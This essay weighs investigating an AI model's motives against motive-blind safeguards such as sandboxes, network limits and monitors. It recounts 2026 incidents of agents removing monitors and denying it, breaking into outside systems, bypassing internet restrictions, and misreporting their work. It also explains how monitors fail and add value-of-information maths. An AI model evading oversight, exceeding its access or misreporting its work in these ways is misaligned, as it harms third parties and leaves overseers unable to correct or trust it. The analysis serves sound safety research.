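# Diagnosing an AI system's motives versus safeguards that work whatever the motives are

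## Two ways to guard against an AI whose motives are unknown

A company that has trained a capable AI model can test what the model can do, but finding out what the model is trying to achieve, if anything, is harder. The company usually has to decide how to use the model before it knows. This matters most when the model works as an agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps with little human oversight, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor.

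A developer who fears harm from an AI whose motives are unknown can respond in two broad ways, with diagnosis or with motive-blind safeguards. Diagnosis is any investigation meant to show what motives a model has, as distinct from what it can do. A motive-blind safeguard is a defence whose design does not depend on why the model might cause harm. For example, a locked door stops both a sleepwalker and a burglar, although the burglar will try harder to open it.

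Both responses draw on the same staff, computing power and time. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers and whether its safeguards would notice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this will occupy six people for four months. Safeguards also take effort. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes a significant restructuring of its research systems to contain its models, and acknowledges that its new requirements, which cover both safeguards and evidence of good behaviour, slow releases.

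### One act, several possible motives

On 20 October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened the internal systems that monitor them. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, an agent running on the model GPT-6.1 Sol suppressed security alerts because it thought an instruction not to send chat messages applied to them too. Three days later an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed a safety monitor during a routine coding job and then wrongly denied it. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still considering whether the cause was overzealous obedience to instructions or a particular tendency to evade monitoring.

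Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, uses "motivation" to mean a pattern inside the model that favours actions expected to lead to some outcome. This definition doesn't require feelings or consciousness. Suppose an agent deletes a monitoring tool. What might have led it to do so?

A hostile model has harm as its goal. It deletes the monitoring tool because the company will suffer without it. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* raises this motive as one conceivable reason for an internal model to sabotage research. A power-seeking model causes harm as a means to resources or freedom from control. For example, it might delete the tool to keep a computation of its own running on the company's machines, because an engineer who saw the alerts would end the job. Models with very different final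 goals could behave this way, since computing power and freedom from interruption help with nearly all goals, a tendency that researchers call instrumental convergence. An indifferent model causes harm as a side effect to which it gives no weight. If asked to make a test system run faster, it might delete the tool because monitoring takes up time.

Score-seeking is a common explanation of observed misbehaviour. A score-seeking model pursues whatever it believes will earn a high grade or reward, and it might delete the tool because a test fails while the tool is running. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* uses the broader term "fitness-seeking" for motivations to do well in training and evaluations. It lists the everyday forms as writing the expected test answers directly into a program, training on the test data, and playing down problems. Finally, the agent may delete the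 tool by mistake because it misreads an instruction or fails to recognise what the tool is for, in which case no motive is at fault.

The monitor has been removed in every case, but what the developer should expect next depends on the motive. If the model made an error, a clearer instruction may fix it, but that will do little about hostility. An indifferent model may leave the monitor alone once removing it no longer helps with the task. A score-seeking model may behave very well wherever it expects to be graded, so its test results are a poor guide to how it behaves elsewhere.

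Real incidents rarely fit just one of these motives, partly because one motive can serve another. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The agents took access that nobody had granted them, which looks like power-seeking, but they took it to get a test result, which looks like score-seeking. They also seem to have given little weight to Hugging Face's interests.

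A model may seek a high score only for the reward, or it may seek one so that the developer will deploy it and give it more freedom later. During training, the two kinds of model can look the same. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* discusses reward-seeking alongside scheming, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines as pretending to be aligned (acting as the developer intends) while secretly pursuing some other agenda. OpenAI compares a schemer to a stock trader who breaks the law and covers his tracks, so that from outside he looks as lawful as an honest colleague, and more effective.

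A model also need not have a single motive. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* speculates that current models seek to appear successful, and that much of this behaviour comes from "a kludge of motivations that perform well in training". On that view, the behaviour involves neither intentional sabotage nor a coherent wrong goal.

The more worrying possibility is coherent misalignment, in which a model has a stable goal that conflicts with the developer's intentions and pursues it across many situations. A single deleted monitor is weak evidence for this. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI systems fail by systematically pursuing the wrong goals or by taking nonsensical actions that serve no goal. They split models' errors into bias, which is consistent across attempts, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next.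 An agent that removes the monitor every time it repeats a task has a bias. This does not prove that it has a goal, since a model that always misreads the same kind of instruction would produce the same pattern.

### Why a developer does not simply know the motives it has produced

Developers do not write a model's motives into it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how they build these systems. A language model is a network of simple connected units, and the strengths of the connections, called weights, determine what it does. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network an immense amount of text, which it learns to predict piece by piece, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever a prediction is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a model with broad knowledge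 that is not specialised for any particular task.

Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm changes the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The grader may be a person, a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs code, or a reward model, which is a second AI system trained to imitate human judgement.

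A grader of this kind scores what the model produces and has no direct access to why the model produced it. Redwood Research gives the example of a circuit that makes an AI more likely to grab trash when trash is nearby. If grabbing trash earns reward, training strengthens that circuit. But training would also strengthen a circuit that promotes any action likely to earn reward, because here it would lead to the same action. The developer cannot tell from the high score or the clean floor which circuit produced the behaviour.

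Training can also produce habits of reasoning that nobody intended. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI researchers Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya studied a part of o3's reinforcement learning that focused on capabilities and came before any safety training. During this part, the share of attempts at alignment tests in which the model said its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though the training contained no alignment tasks. They found no sign of the openly malicious persona that other experiments have produced, which is some evidence against hostility in that model. They also judged that reasoning about graders and oversight may be hard to classify as an end in itself or a means to something else.

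The researchers could see such remarks because they could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. Developers now train many models to reason this way because it improves their results in mathematics, coding and science. But when Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied cases in which the model misbehaved, the reason was "not directly interpretable from reading the chain of thought", even though that seems the obvious place to look for a motive.

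In one of their test scenarios, the model has to keep a log in which some values exceed a required limit, and it can falsify the record to avoid a penalty. Between a late stage of capability training and the released version of o3, the rate of misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have learned to stop writing down its reasoning about oversight. OpenAI was still working on a way to distinguish the two.

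### What diagnosis consists of

Diagnostic work falls into three families. One is the propensity test, which examines what a model tends to do when it has the chance, rather than what it can do. For example, a tester might give an agent an impossible programming task and see whether it falsely claims to have finished. Working with Apollo Research to study scheming, OpenAI counted covert actions, meaning deliberate withholding or distortion of task-relevant information. Special training cut o3's rate of such actions from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI cautions that models' growing ability to recognise tests may confound this result, so it is unclear how much of the drop reflects a change of motive.

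A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to have a known flaw, so that they can test methods for finding it. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes one that seeks high scores. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high marks to any recipe containing chocolate, and taught the model that these errors were real. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited errors outside those 47, and since only the belief that reward models liked them connected the 52 behaviours, the researchers could be confident about the motive. They also trained the model to conceal this motive, and had teams who did not know what it was look for it, in an exercise called an auditing game.

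Interpretability methods read a model's internal computations, not only its outputs. In the same Anthropic experiment, researchers examined the model's internal activity while it was adding chocolate to a recipe. They found activity related to the errors of reward models alongside activity related to cooking. By switching the reward-model activity on and off, they showed that it helped cause the model to add the chocolate. An auditor who read only the recipe would have seen that the chocolate was odd, but not what led the model to add it.

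To find out why the two agents weakened their monitoring, OpenAI plans to build paired evaluations, resume the agents repeatedly from the same point, and probe the models' internal activations, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026). Two paired tests might differ only in whether the tool blocking the agent is a safety monitor or ordinary software. If the agent removes both equally often, it is less likely to have a special aversion to monitoring. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI, divides such cases into means, motive and opportunity. It wants independent researchers to lead or review these investigations.

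### Safeguards that ignore motive, and tools that do both jobs

OpenAI's protections for models in training provide four examples of the other approach. A sandbox limits the model's privileges. A virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and a network perimeter cuts the whole cluster of machines off from the internet. A monitor checks what the model does so that people or other software can intervene. Developers layer such measures so that if one fails, another may still work. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

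Of the four safeguards, monitoring is the least separate from diagnosing motives. A monitor that checks only actions can flag the deletion of a safety tool whatever the reason for it. But many monitors also rely on the chain of thought, which is evidence for a diagnosis too, and these work better when the model writes down its intention to cheat.

Diagnosis also depends on safeguards, because a monitor that can stop an act also records how the agent came to attempt it. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that its tests before deployment had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from those failures and added more monitoring before it restored limited access. But OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that when safeguards block an action, they limit what the company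 can learn about how the model would otherwise have acted. The same post describes AI auditors that search for ways to make a model misbehave, which lets OpenAI check whether its safeguards would detect and contain the misbehaviour they provoke.

### The case for each

The argument for putting safeguards first is that they can work before anyone understands the model. OpenAI says it relies heavily on security and sandboxing during research because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. An effective barrier works against an agent that is hostile, score-seeking or confused, and against one with a motive nobody thought to test for.

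The argument for diagnosis is that a safeguard can block bad behavior without removing its cause. In July 2026 thezvi called AI control, the practice of containing models that may be misaligned, "a fine defense-in-depth strategy", but raised the prospect of models that will circumvent restrictions whenever they can to complete a task. A developer who knows the motive can try to train it out, or can drop a burdensome restriction if the motive turns out to be harmless. The diagnosis's value of information is the expected benefit of making that choice after the finding instead of before it.

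## What safeguards that ignore motive cost and cover

How much a developer gains from diagnosing an AI system's motives depends on the defences it already has. Suppose an investigation finds that an agent would attack outside computers if it could reach them. If the agent works in a sealed environment that has held up under hard testing, the finding would prevent little additional harm. If the agent could get out of that environment, the same finding could prevent a break-in. So a developer needs to know what its safeguards cover and cost before deciding how much to spend on a diagnosis.

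### What each safeguard blocks

Isolation keeps the effects of an agent's actions inside a closed space. OpenAI does this with sandboxes for some training and testing tasks, such as editing a presentation. A sound sandbox stops a hostile model from wrecking the company's real systems, a power-seeking model from taking over more machines, and an indifferent model from damaging anything outside as a by-product of its task. But isolation doesn't protect against flaws in work that people take out of the sandbox and use, such as code that an engineer copies into a product.

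Network limits restrict which computers an agent can reach. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes controls designed to prevent one compromised task from giving access, by itself, to the internet or other internal networks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. Such limits protect outsiders from an attack, from a model that wants their computing power, and from one that would flood their servers out of indifference. They don't protect systems on the agent's side of the barrier, and they make work harder for agents that need the web.

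Restricted permissions limit what an agent can do with the systems it is supposed to use. For example, an agent with no access to customer records can't leak them out of malice, use them to gain influence or delete them to save space. But useful work requires some permissions, and an agent can misuse those. OpenAI describes a model whose commands kept hanging. The model then issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on that machine. The command timed out, but if it had gone through, the model's permissions would have set the limit of the damage.

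Monitoring lets the agent act while checking for signs of trouble. In the system that OpenAI described in August 2026, detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a small piece of text). They pass anything worrying to AI investigators, which use more computing power and examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An unauthorised login can set off the alarm whether the model is trying to cause damage, gain access for later or just finish its task. Monitoring doesn't prevent harm that the agent completes before somebody steps in. After its own incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that shortens this delay by blocking attempts to escape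 a test environment before the action runs.

With human approval, a person decides whether an agent may act. The person can refuse to let the agent delete a database, whether it wants to hurt the company, remove a constraint on itself or free up storage. However, approvers often see one action at a time. OpenAI found that each step its long-running model took could look acceptable while the sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved. People also misjudge warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff looked into an alert on 27 June and decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

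Staged access limits how many people and systems a new model can affect while the developer is still learning how it behaves. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI planned to offer the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers before a wider group of defenders. If a harmful motive shows up early, it then does less damage. The first users still bear the risk, and the early stages will not reveal a harmful motive in a model that behaves well until more people have access to it.

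### What the safeguards cost

Monitoring takes extra compute whenever the monitored model runs. OpenAI estimated in August that it adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the monitored inference, which means running a model rather than adjusting its weights. OpenAI required this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the stronger Astra, it required monitoring of all inference with tools.

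The 20% figure is OpenAI's own estimate, and the company says the overhead varies substantially between workloads. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* cites a spokesperson who said the figure reflects internal research, so it is a poor guide to the overhead of monitoring customers' use. It also covers only computing power, not the staff who answer the alerts.

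Delay is harder to quantify. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Another incident in September led to an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

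OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gives no figures. The safeguards don't account for all of the delay, because OpenAI also spent part of the August hold on something closer to diagnosis, running smaller experiments to gather evidence that its models were aligned.

Anthropic began a security drive in April, before it knew of any incident. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. After the incidents came to light in July, it paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

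False alarms also disrupt customers' work. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work with no obvious link to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users may be able to review a paused action and continue, but for customers using OpenAI's API, the task stops.

### The training run of 20 September

On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent in a training run was trying to answer a question about a person who had written a blog post. OpenAI had given the agent a stored copy of the web to search and meant it to have no access to the live internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that when the searches failed, the agent guessed that the question came from a public test and looked for the answer in that test's data. When this also failed, it probed its network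 connection, found a gap in the restrictions and used it to consult an outside chatbot. After a trial question worked, it sent 18 more.

In its safety case, the argument for why the run was safe to conduct, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The network barrier failed, but monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, Mint reports. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, which left staff confused about whether it was supposed to. They ended it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer had acknowledged the alert. If OpenAI's 30-minute rule covered this alert, the response took about five times as long as the rule allowed.

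The harm seems to have been slight, and the agent appears to have been trying to complete its task. But a hostile model could have used the same gap and delay, and could have done far more harm in two and a half hours. OpenAI later added blocking controls at two independent layers and abandoned the model. The existing reward signal had already penalised the behaviour, so penalising an act in training does not guarantee that the model will refrain from it, which is one reason to have a barrier as well.

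### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

In Anthropic's case the barrier was missing from the start. The company was running capture-the-flag exercises, cybersecurity tests in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the instructions told Claude, the company's family of models, that it had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside firm that supplied the test environment. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations. In one of these runs, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers.

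In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, in transcripts its first search had missed. According to its later assessment, it then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or worse severity. Each of the seven runs in the four incidents involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. A live monitor would have had ample time to raise an alarm, but Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, and did so afterwards. A letter from the office of US Rep. Casar complained that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for roughly three months. The fourth incident dated from January, so it had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

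Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single safeguard, the configuration of the test environment. It now wants test operators to check that the environment is sealed before every evaluation, state in the instructions what is out of bounds, and run a live monitor that can stop the test. It also wants them to confirm that each challenge is solvable, because an agent given an impossible task will often look elsewhere for a way to complete it.

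The company has changed its explanation of why the models acted as they did. In July it judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude's written reasoning kept describing the targets as part of a simulation. In the later assessment it said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. It now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on.

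On both accounts, working isolation would have kept the models away from their victims, and Anthropic believes it would have prevented the incidents. This is strong evidence for prioritizing safeguards that ignore motive. A sealed network would have protected the victims from January onwards, whereas the diagnosis could begin only after the harm and needed a major revision within weeks.

Without the barrier, though, the outcome depended on the model. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but continued, assuming the company was part of the exercise. An unreleased research model stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real. This may have been luck, since the model usually carried on when Anthropic re-ran it from points in the same transcript.

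Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors caught such behaviour reliably. The classifiers that normally block dangerous autonomous actions in its coding product would have stopped two of the three. A separate monitor that reads the chain of thought after the event missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's mistaken reasoning misled the monitor. These results deserve some caution because Anthropic already knew what had happened when it ran the tests, and a monitor that catches last summer's incidents may still miss one that nobody has thought of.

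### How far these defences really ignore motive

A safeguard can be designed without considering motive, but whether it is strong enough still depends on how skilled the model is and how hard it tries. For example, OpenAI asked its long-running model to improve a method for training small language models and to post the results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to submit results to a public website. The model followed those instead, and spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox so that it could submit there. Earlier models had given up at this step, so the same sandbox had been adequate for them, though perhaps only because they stopped trying.

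Motive greatly affects how long a model keeps trying and whether it hides the attempt, though nothing in this episode suggests hostility. If two barriers each let through one attempt in ten, and their failures are unrelated, one attempt in a hundred gets past both. An agent that carelessly runs into the barriers once will almost certainly stay inside. But an agent that makes a hundred separate attempts has about a 63% chance of getting out at least once, unless somebody notices the failures and stops it. Its chances are higher still if it can learn from each failure or wait until both barriers are weak.

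Anthropic found that Claude never tried to hide evidence of its actions in the four incidents, and that no instance worked with another. An agent that openly describes its plan is fairly easy for a monitor to catch. Human approval is also vulnerable to concealment, because the approver often relies on the agent's own account of what an action is for. A safeguard's record of catching careless agents is therefore weak evidence that it would catch one that was deliberately evading it.

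A developer can partly remove this dependence by testing its defences against an agent that is trying to defeat them. OpenAI did this after strengthening its containment, partly by building offline environments for training and evaluation, as its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes. It had teams of AI agents attack the new defences, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws before it resumed training on 1 October.

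OpenAI says that it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while concealing their activity from its monitors, but this doesn't rule out a route that takes real effort. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, discovered a flaw that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

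Even a hard test of this kind depends on the attacking model doing its best. A model with a motive to keep the barriers weak could report fewer flaws than it found. The test also goes out of date when a more capable model arrives. OpenAI says that its monitoring "cannot replace good alignment of our models as capabilities increase".

### Why containment does little about quietly poor work

All of these defences work best when harm involves a prohibited action, such as entering a forbidden system or deleting a protected file. An agent can do its assigned job badly without taking any such action. Suppose a developer asks a model to look for weaknesses in a new monitoring system, and the model finds six but reports four. It has stayed in its sandbox, used only the tools it was given, and delivered a plausible report.

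Any of the three motives could lead a model to report only four weaknesses when more exist. A hostile model might want the remaining weaknesses to cause damage later, and a power-seeking model might want to use them. An indifferent model might stop at four because that looks like enough. The developer runs the model to get its work, so a barrier that blocked the report would defeat the purpose.

Something like the indifferent version is already familiar. According to Mint, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described "model laziness", in which a model puts less effort into hard tasks. OpenAI had to weigh curing this against the risk that a more persistent model would do something unsafe or exceed its authority. In tests, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes did not accurately report what it had and had not done, so its own report of its effort would be weak evidence.

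The obvious remedy is to check the work, which takes little effort for some tasks. A program can verify a formal proof or run code against a set of tests. But checking whether a search for weaknesses was thorough may mean repeating the search, which takes about as much effort as the original.

Checking a sample of a model's work takes less effort than checking all of it, but misses more. If a model spoils one task in 200 and reviewers recheck 5% of its work, they will find an average of one spoiled task for every 4,000 the model completes, even if they never overlook a flaw. That one may look exactly like an honest mistake. Diagnosing the model's motives adds more here than behind a sound network barrier, because sampling leaves so much of the risk in place.

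### What monitored use teaches

Staged access also provides evidence about how a model behaves, and it can do so where tests fall short. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real-world deployment, which makes testing before release less reliable. Real use avoids that problem because the tasks are genuine, and it also lasts longer. OpenAI's existing tests missed the failures of its long-running model partly because they suited shorter tasks, while the model could work on its own for days.

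When OpenAI examined those failures, it found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs. It trained the model to remember them better, and the model then stayed aligned for longer. Although this finding came from a safeguard, it is relevant to motive, because a model that breaks a rule because it has forgotten it needs a different remedy from one that remembers the rule and breaks it anyway.

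OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved, this time with a monitor that followed the whole course of the model's work and could pause it. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI gives no rates, and the replays were imperfect because the model did not always attempt the same actions again. Several weeks after restoring limited access, the company had seen no serious circumvention.

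The drawback of learning from staged use is that the failures are real. OpenAI quickly closed the unauthorised public submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and several later record-setting entries cited it. In this case the method was a useful training technique. Staged use also reveals only the failures that somebody notices, so it is much better at exposing a model that makes mistakes than one that is waiting for an opportunity to misbehave.

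## Calculating what a diagnosis is worth

A developer that has isolated, restricted and monitored its model still faces some risk, and it could pay for a diagnosis to reduce that risk. Whether the diagnosis is worth paying for depends mostly on what the developer would do differently after seeing the result. The standard way to calculate its value in decision analysis is to take the expected loss of choosing now (the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability) and subtract the expected loss of choosing after seeing the result.

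### The clairvoyant

The calculation comes from the engineer Ronald Howard's "Information Value Theory" (1966), reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). Claude Shannon's earlier theory of communication measured information by probabilities alone. Howard pointed out that, by this measure, if losing all your money on the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally probable, news of either carries the same amount of information. Someone making a decision needs a measure that also accounts for the consequences.

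Howard imagined a clairvoyant who offers, for a fee, to reveal an unknown fact before a decision. His example is a company bidding for a contract. The company doesn't know its own costs (anything from 0 to 1) or its rivals' lowest bid (anything from 0 to 2). Its best bid is 1.25, which gives an expected profit of 27/96. If the clairvoyant reveals the company's costs, the expected profit rises by only 1/96. If he reveals the rivals' lowest bid, it rises by 27/96, which doubles it.

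Knowing the rivals' bid is worth 27 times as much as knowing the company's own costs because the company can do more with that information. Once it knows the rivals' bid, it can bid just below and be sure of winning, whereas knowing its own costs only keeps it out of contracts that would lose money. The difference in uncertainty can't explain the 27-fold difference in value, since the rivals' bid has only twice the range of the company's costs.

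For an AI developer, the uncertain fact is whether the model is misaligned. Let p be the probability that it is. For each action open to the developer, let A be the loss if the model is aligned and M the loss if it is misaligned. Then:

Expected loss when choosing now = the smallest value, across the actions, of (1 − p) × A + p × M

Expected loss with perfect information = (1 − p) × (smallest A) + p × (smallest M)

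The value of perfect information is the first figure minus the second. Howard worked with profits instead of losses, but the subtraction is the same. No real investigation can do better than a clairvoyant, so this value is an upper limit on what any diagnosis of the same question is worth. A developer can sometimes reject an expensive proposal on this basis alone.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented, and the units could be millions of dollars or anything else the developer cares about. A developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is misaligned. It can release the model with light safeguards, release it with heavy safeguards, or withhold it. With light safeguards, the developer loses nothing if the model is aligned and 1,000 if it is misaligned. With heavy safeguards, the developer always loses 20, plus another 200 if the model is misaligned. If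 the developer withholds the model, it always loses 60 in benefits.

| Action | Loss if aligned | Loss if misaligned | Expected loss at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light safeguards | 0 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Heavy safeguards | 20 | 220 | 40 |
| Withhold the model | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Without a diagnosis, the developer should choose heavy safeguards, which have an expected loss of 40. With a perfect diagnosis, it would use light safeguards if the model is aligned, at no loss, and withhold the model if it is misaligned, at a loss of 60. Since the model has a 10% chance of being misaligned, the expected loss would be 6, so a perfect diagnosis is worth 34.

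Of this 34, 18 comes from not applying the heavy safeguards to an aligned model (a 90% chance of saving 20). The other 16 comes from withholding a misaligned model that would have done damage despite the safeguards. So on these numbers, more than half the benefit of a diagnosis comes from the chance of finding that the model is harmless.

The developer's best action changes at two probabilities, its decision thresholds. Light and heavy safeguards have the same expected loss when 1,000p = 20 + 200p, or p = 2.5%. Heavy safeguards and withholding have the same expected loss when 20 + 200p = 60, or p = 20%. So the developer should use light safeguards below 2.5%, use heavy safeguards between 2.5% and 20%, and withhold the model above 20%.

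### Tests that make mistakes

Howard noted that the clairvoyant could be imperfect, because of chance or the source's "incompetence or mendacity or both." For a test that either flags a model or passes it, two numbers describe the imperfection. The sensitivity, s, is the share of misaligned models that the test flags, and the false-positive rate, f, is the share of aligned models that it flags.

The developer now chooses its best action twice, once for each result:

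Loss from flagged models = the smallest value, across the actions, of (1 − p) × f × A + p × s × M

Loss from models that pass = the smallest value, across the actions, of (1 − p) × (1 − f) × A + p × (1 − s) × M

These two figures already include the probability of each result, so their sum is the expected loss with the test. The value of the test is the expected loss of choosing now minus that sum.

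Of 1,000 models like this one, 100 would be misaligned. A test with 90% sensitivity and a 10% false-positive rate would flag 90 of the misaligned models and 90 of the 900 aligned ones. A flagged model therefore has a 50% chance of being misaligned, so the developer should withhold it. Of the 820 models that pass, 10 (1.2%) are misaligned, so light safeguards are enough. The test reduces the expected loss from 40 to 20.8, so it is worth 19.2.

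With the false-positive rate held at 10%, less sensitive tests are worth much less:

| Sensitivity | Chance of misalignment after a flag | Chance after a pass | Best action after a flag | Best action after a pass | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 1.2% | Withhold | Light safeguards | 19.2 |
| 70% | 44% | 3.6% | Withhold | Heavy safeguards | 7.6 |
| 30% | 25% | 8.0% | Withhold | Heavy safeguards | 1.2 |
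| 15% | 14% | 9.5% | Heavy safeguards | Heavy safeguards | 0 |

The test with 15% sensitivity provides some information, because a flag raises the chance of misalignment from 10% to 14%. But the developer would use heavy safeguards at either probability, so it should not pay anything for the test. Doctors face the same problem. In an example from a National Academies Press volume, an exercise test leaves a patient with a 98% chance of disease if the result is abnormal and a 76% chance if it is normal. Many doctors would conclude that the test is not worth doing for diagnosis, since 76% may well be enough to justify treatment.

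Clearing a model takes a much better test than incriminating one. With a 10% false-positive rate, a flag justifies withholding the model once sensitivity exceeds 22.5%, but a pass justifies dropping the heavy safeguards only once sensitivity exceeds about 79%. Below that level, too many of the models that pass are misaligned, and each one could do 1,000 of damage.

This makes extra sensitivity most valuable near the top of the range. Each extra percentage point adds 0.16 to the value of the test between 22.5% and 79%, and 0.94 above 79%. A developer whose test has 70% sensitivity therefore gains fairly little by raising it to 75%, but a lot by raising it to 90%.

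A test with low sensitivity can still be useful, though. If the developer could cut the false-positive rate of the test with 15% sensitivity from 10% to 1%, a flag would mean a 63% chance of misalignment and the test would be worth about 2. Such a test can convincingly identify a few misaligned models, but passing it doesn't show that a model is aligned.

### Treating without testing

Doctors reached a similar method by asking when to treat a patient without testing first. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. A test makes sense only between the two, where its result will determine whether the doctor treats the patient.

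Putting motive-blind safeguards on every model is like treating every patient without testing. This is often sensible, as with malaria, which can kill a young child and has an effective, fairly cheap treatment. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* explains, in a study of rural Burkina Faso, that fever alone justifies treating a child where malaria is endemic and no test is available. Once a rapid test exists, the doctor should use it only if the result might change that decision. The same logic applies to HIV patients in Uganda with suspected tuberculosis. According to *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB*, some are so likely to have the disease that they would need treatment even after a negative result, so their doctors should skip the test.

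Kohn (2009), in *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*, sets out the algebra. Let B be the cost of failing to treat someone who is ill, C the cost of treating someone who is well, and T the cost of the test. Setting the expected cost of testing equal to that of doing nothing, and then to that of treating everyone, gives:

Testing threshold = (f × C + T) / (s × B + f × C)

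Test-treatment threshold = ((1 − f) × C − T) / ((1 − s) × B + (1 − f) × C)

In the invented example, suppose the developer can't withhold the model and must choose between light and heavy safeguards, with heavy safeguards as the treatment. Failing to apply them to a misaligned model costs an extra 780 (1,000 minus 220), and applying them to an aligned one costs 20. If the test with 90% sensitivity is free, it is worth running when the chance of misalignment is between about 0.3% and 19%, a range that includes the developer's 10%. With the 70% test, the upper threshold drops to about 7%, so the developer should apply heavy safeguards without testing. The 70% test was worth 7.6 in the full example only because a flag could lead the developer to withhold the model.

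In Kohn's formulas, a higher test cost also narrows the range in which the test is worth running. If the 90% test costs 5, that range shrinks to between about 1% and 13.5%. If it costs 10, the range ends at about 8%, above which the developer should go straight to heavy safeguards.

*Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (Felder and Mayrhofer, 2017) extends the medical thresholds to cover treatments that sometimes don't work. Safeguards can also fail, and the AI example includes this as the 200 of damage that a misaligned model does despite heavy safeguards.

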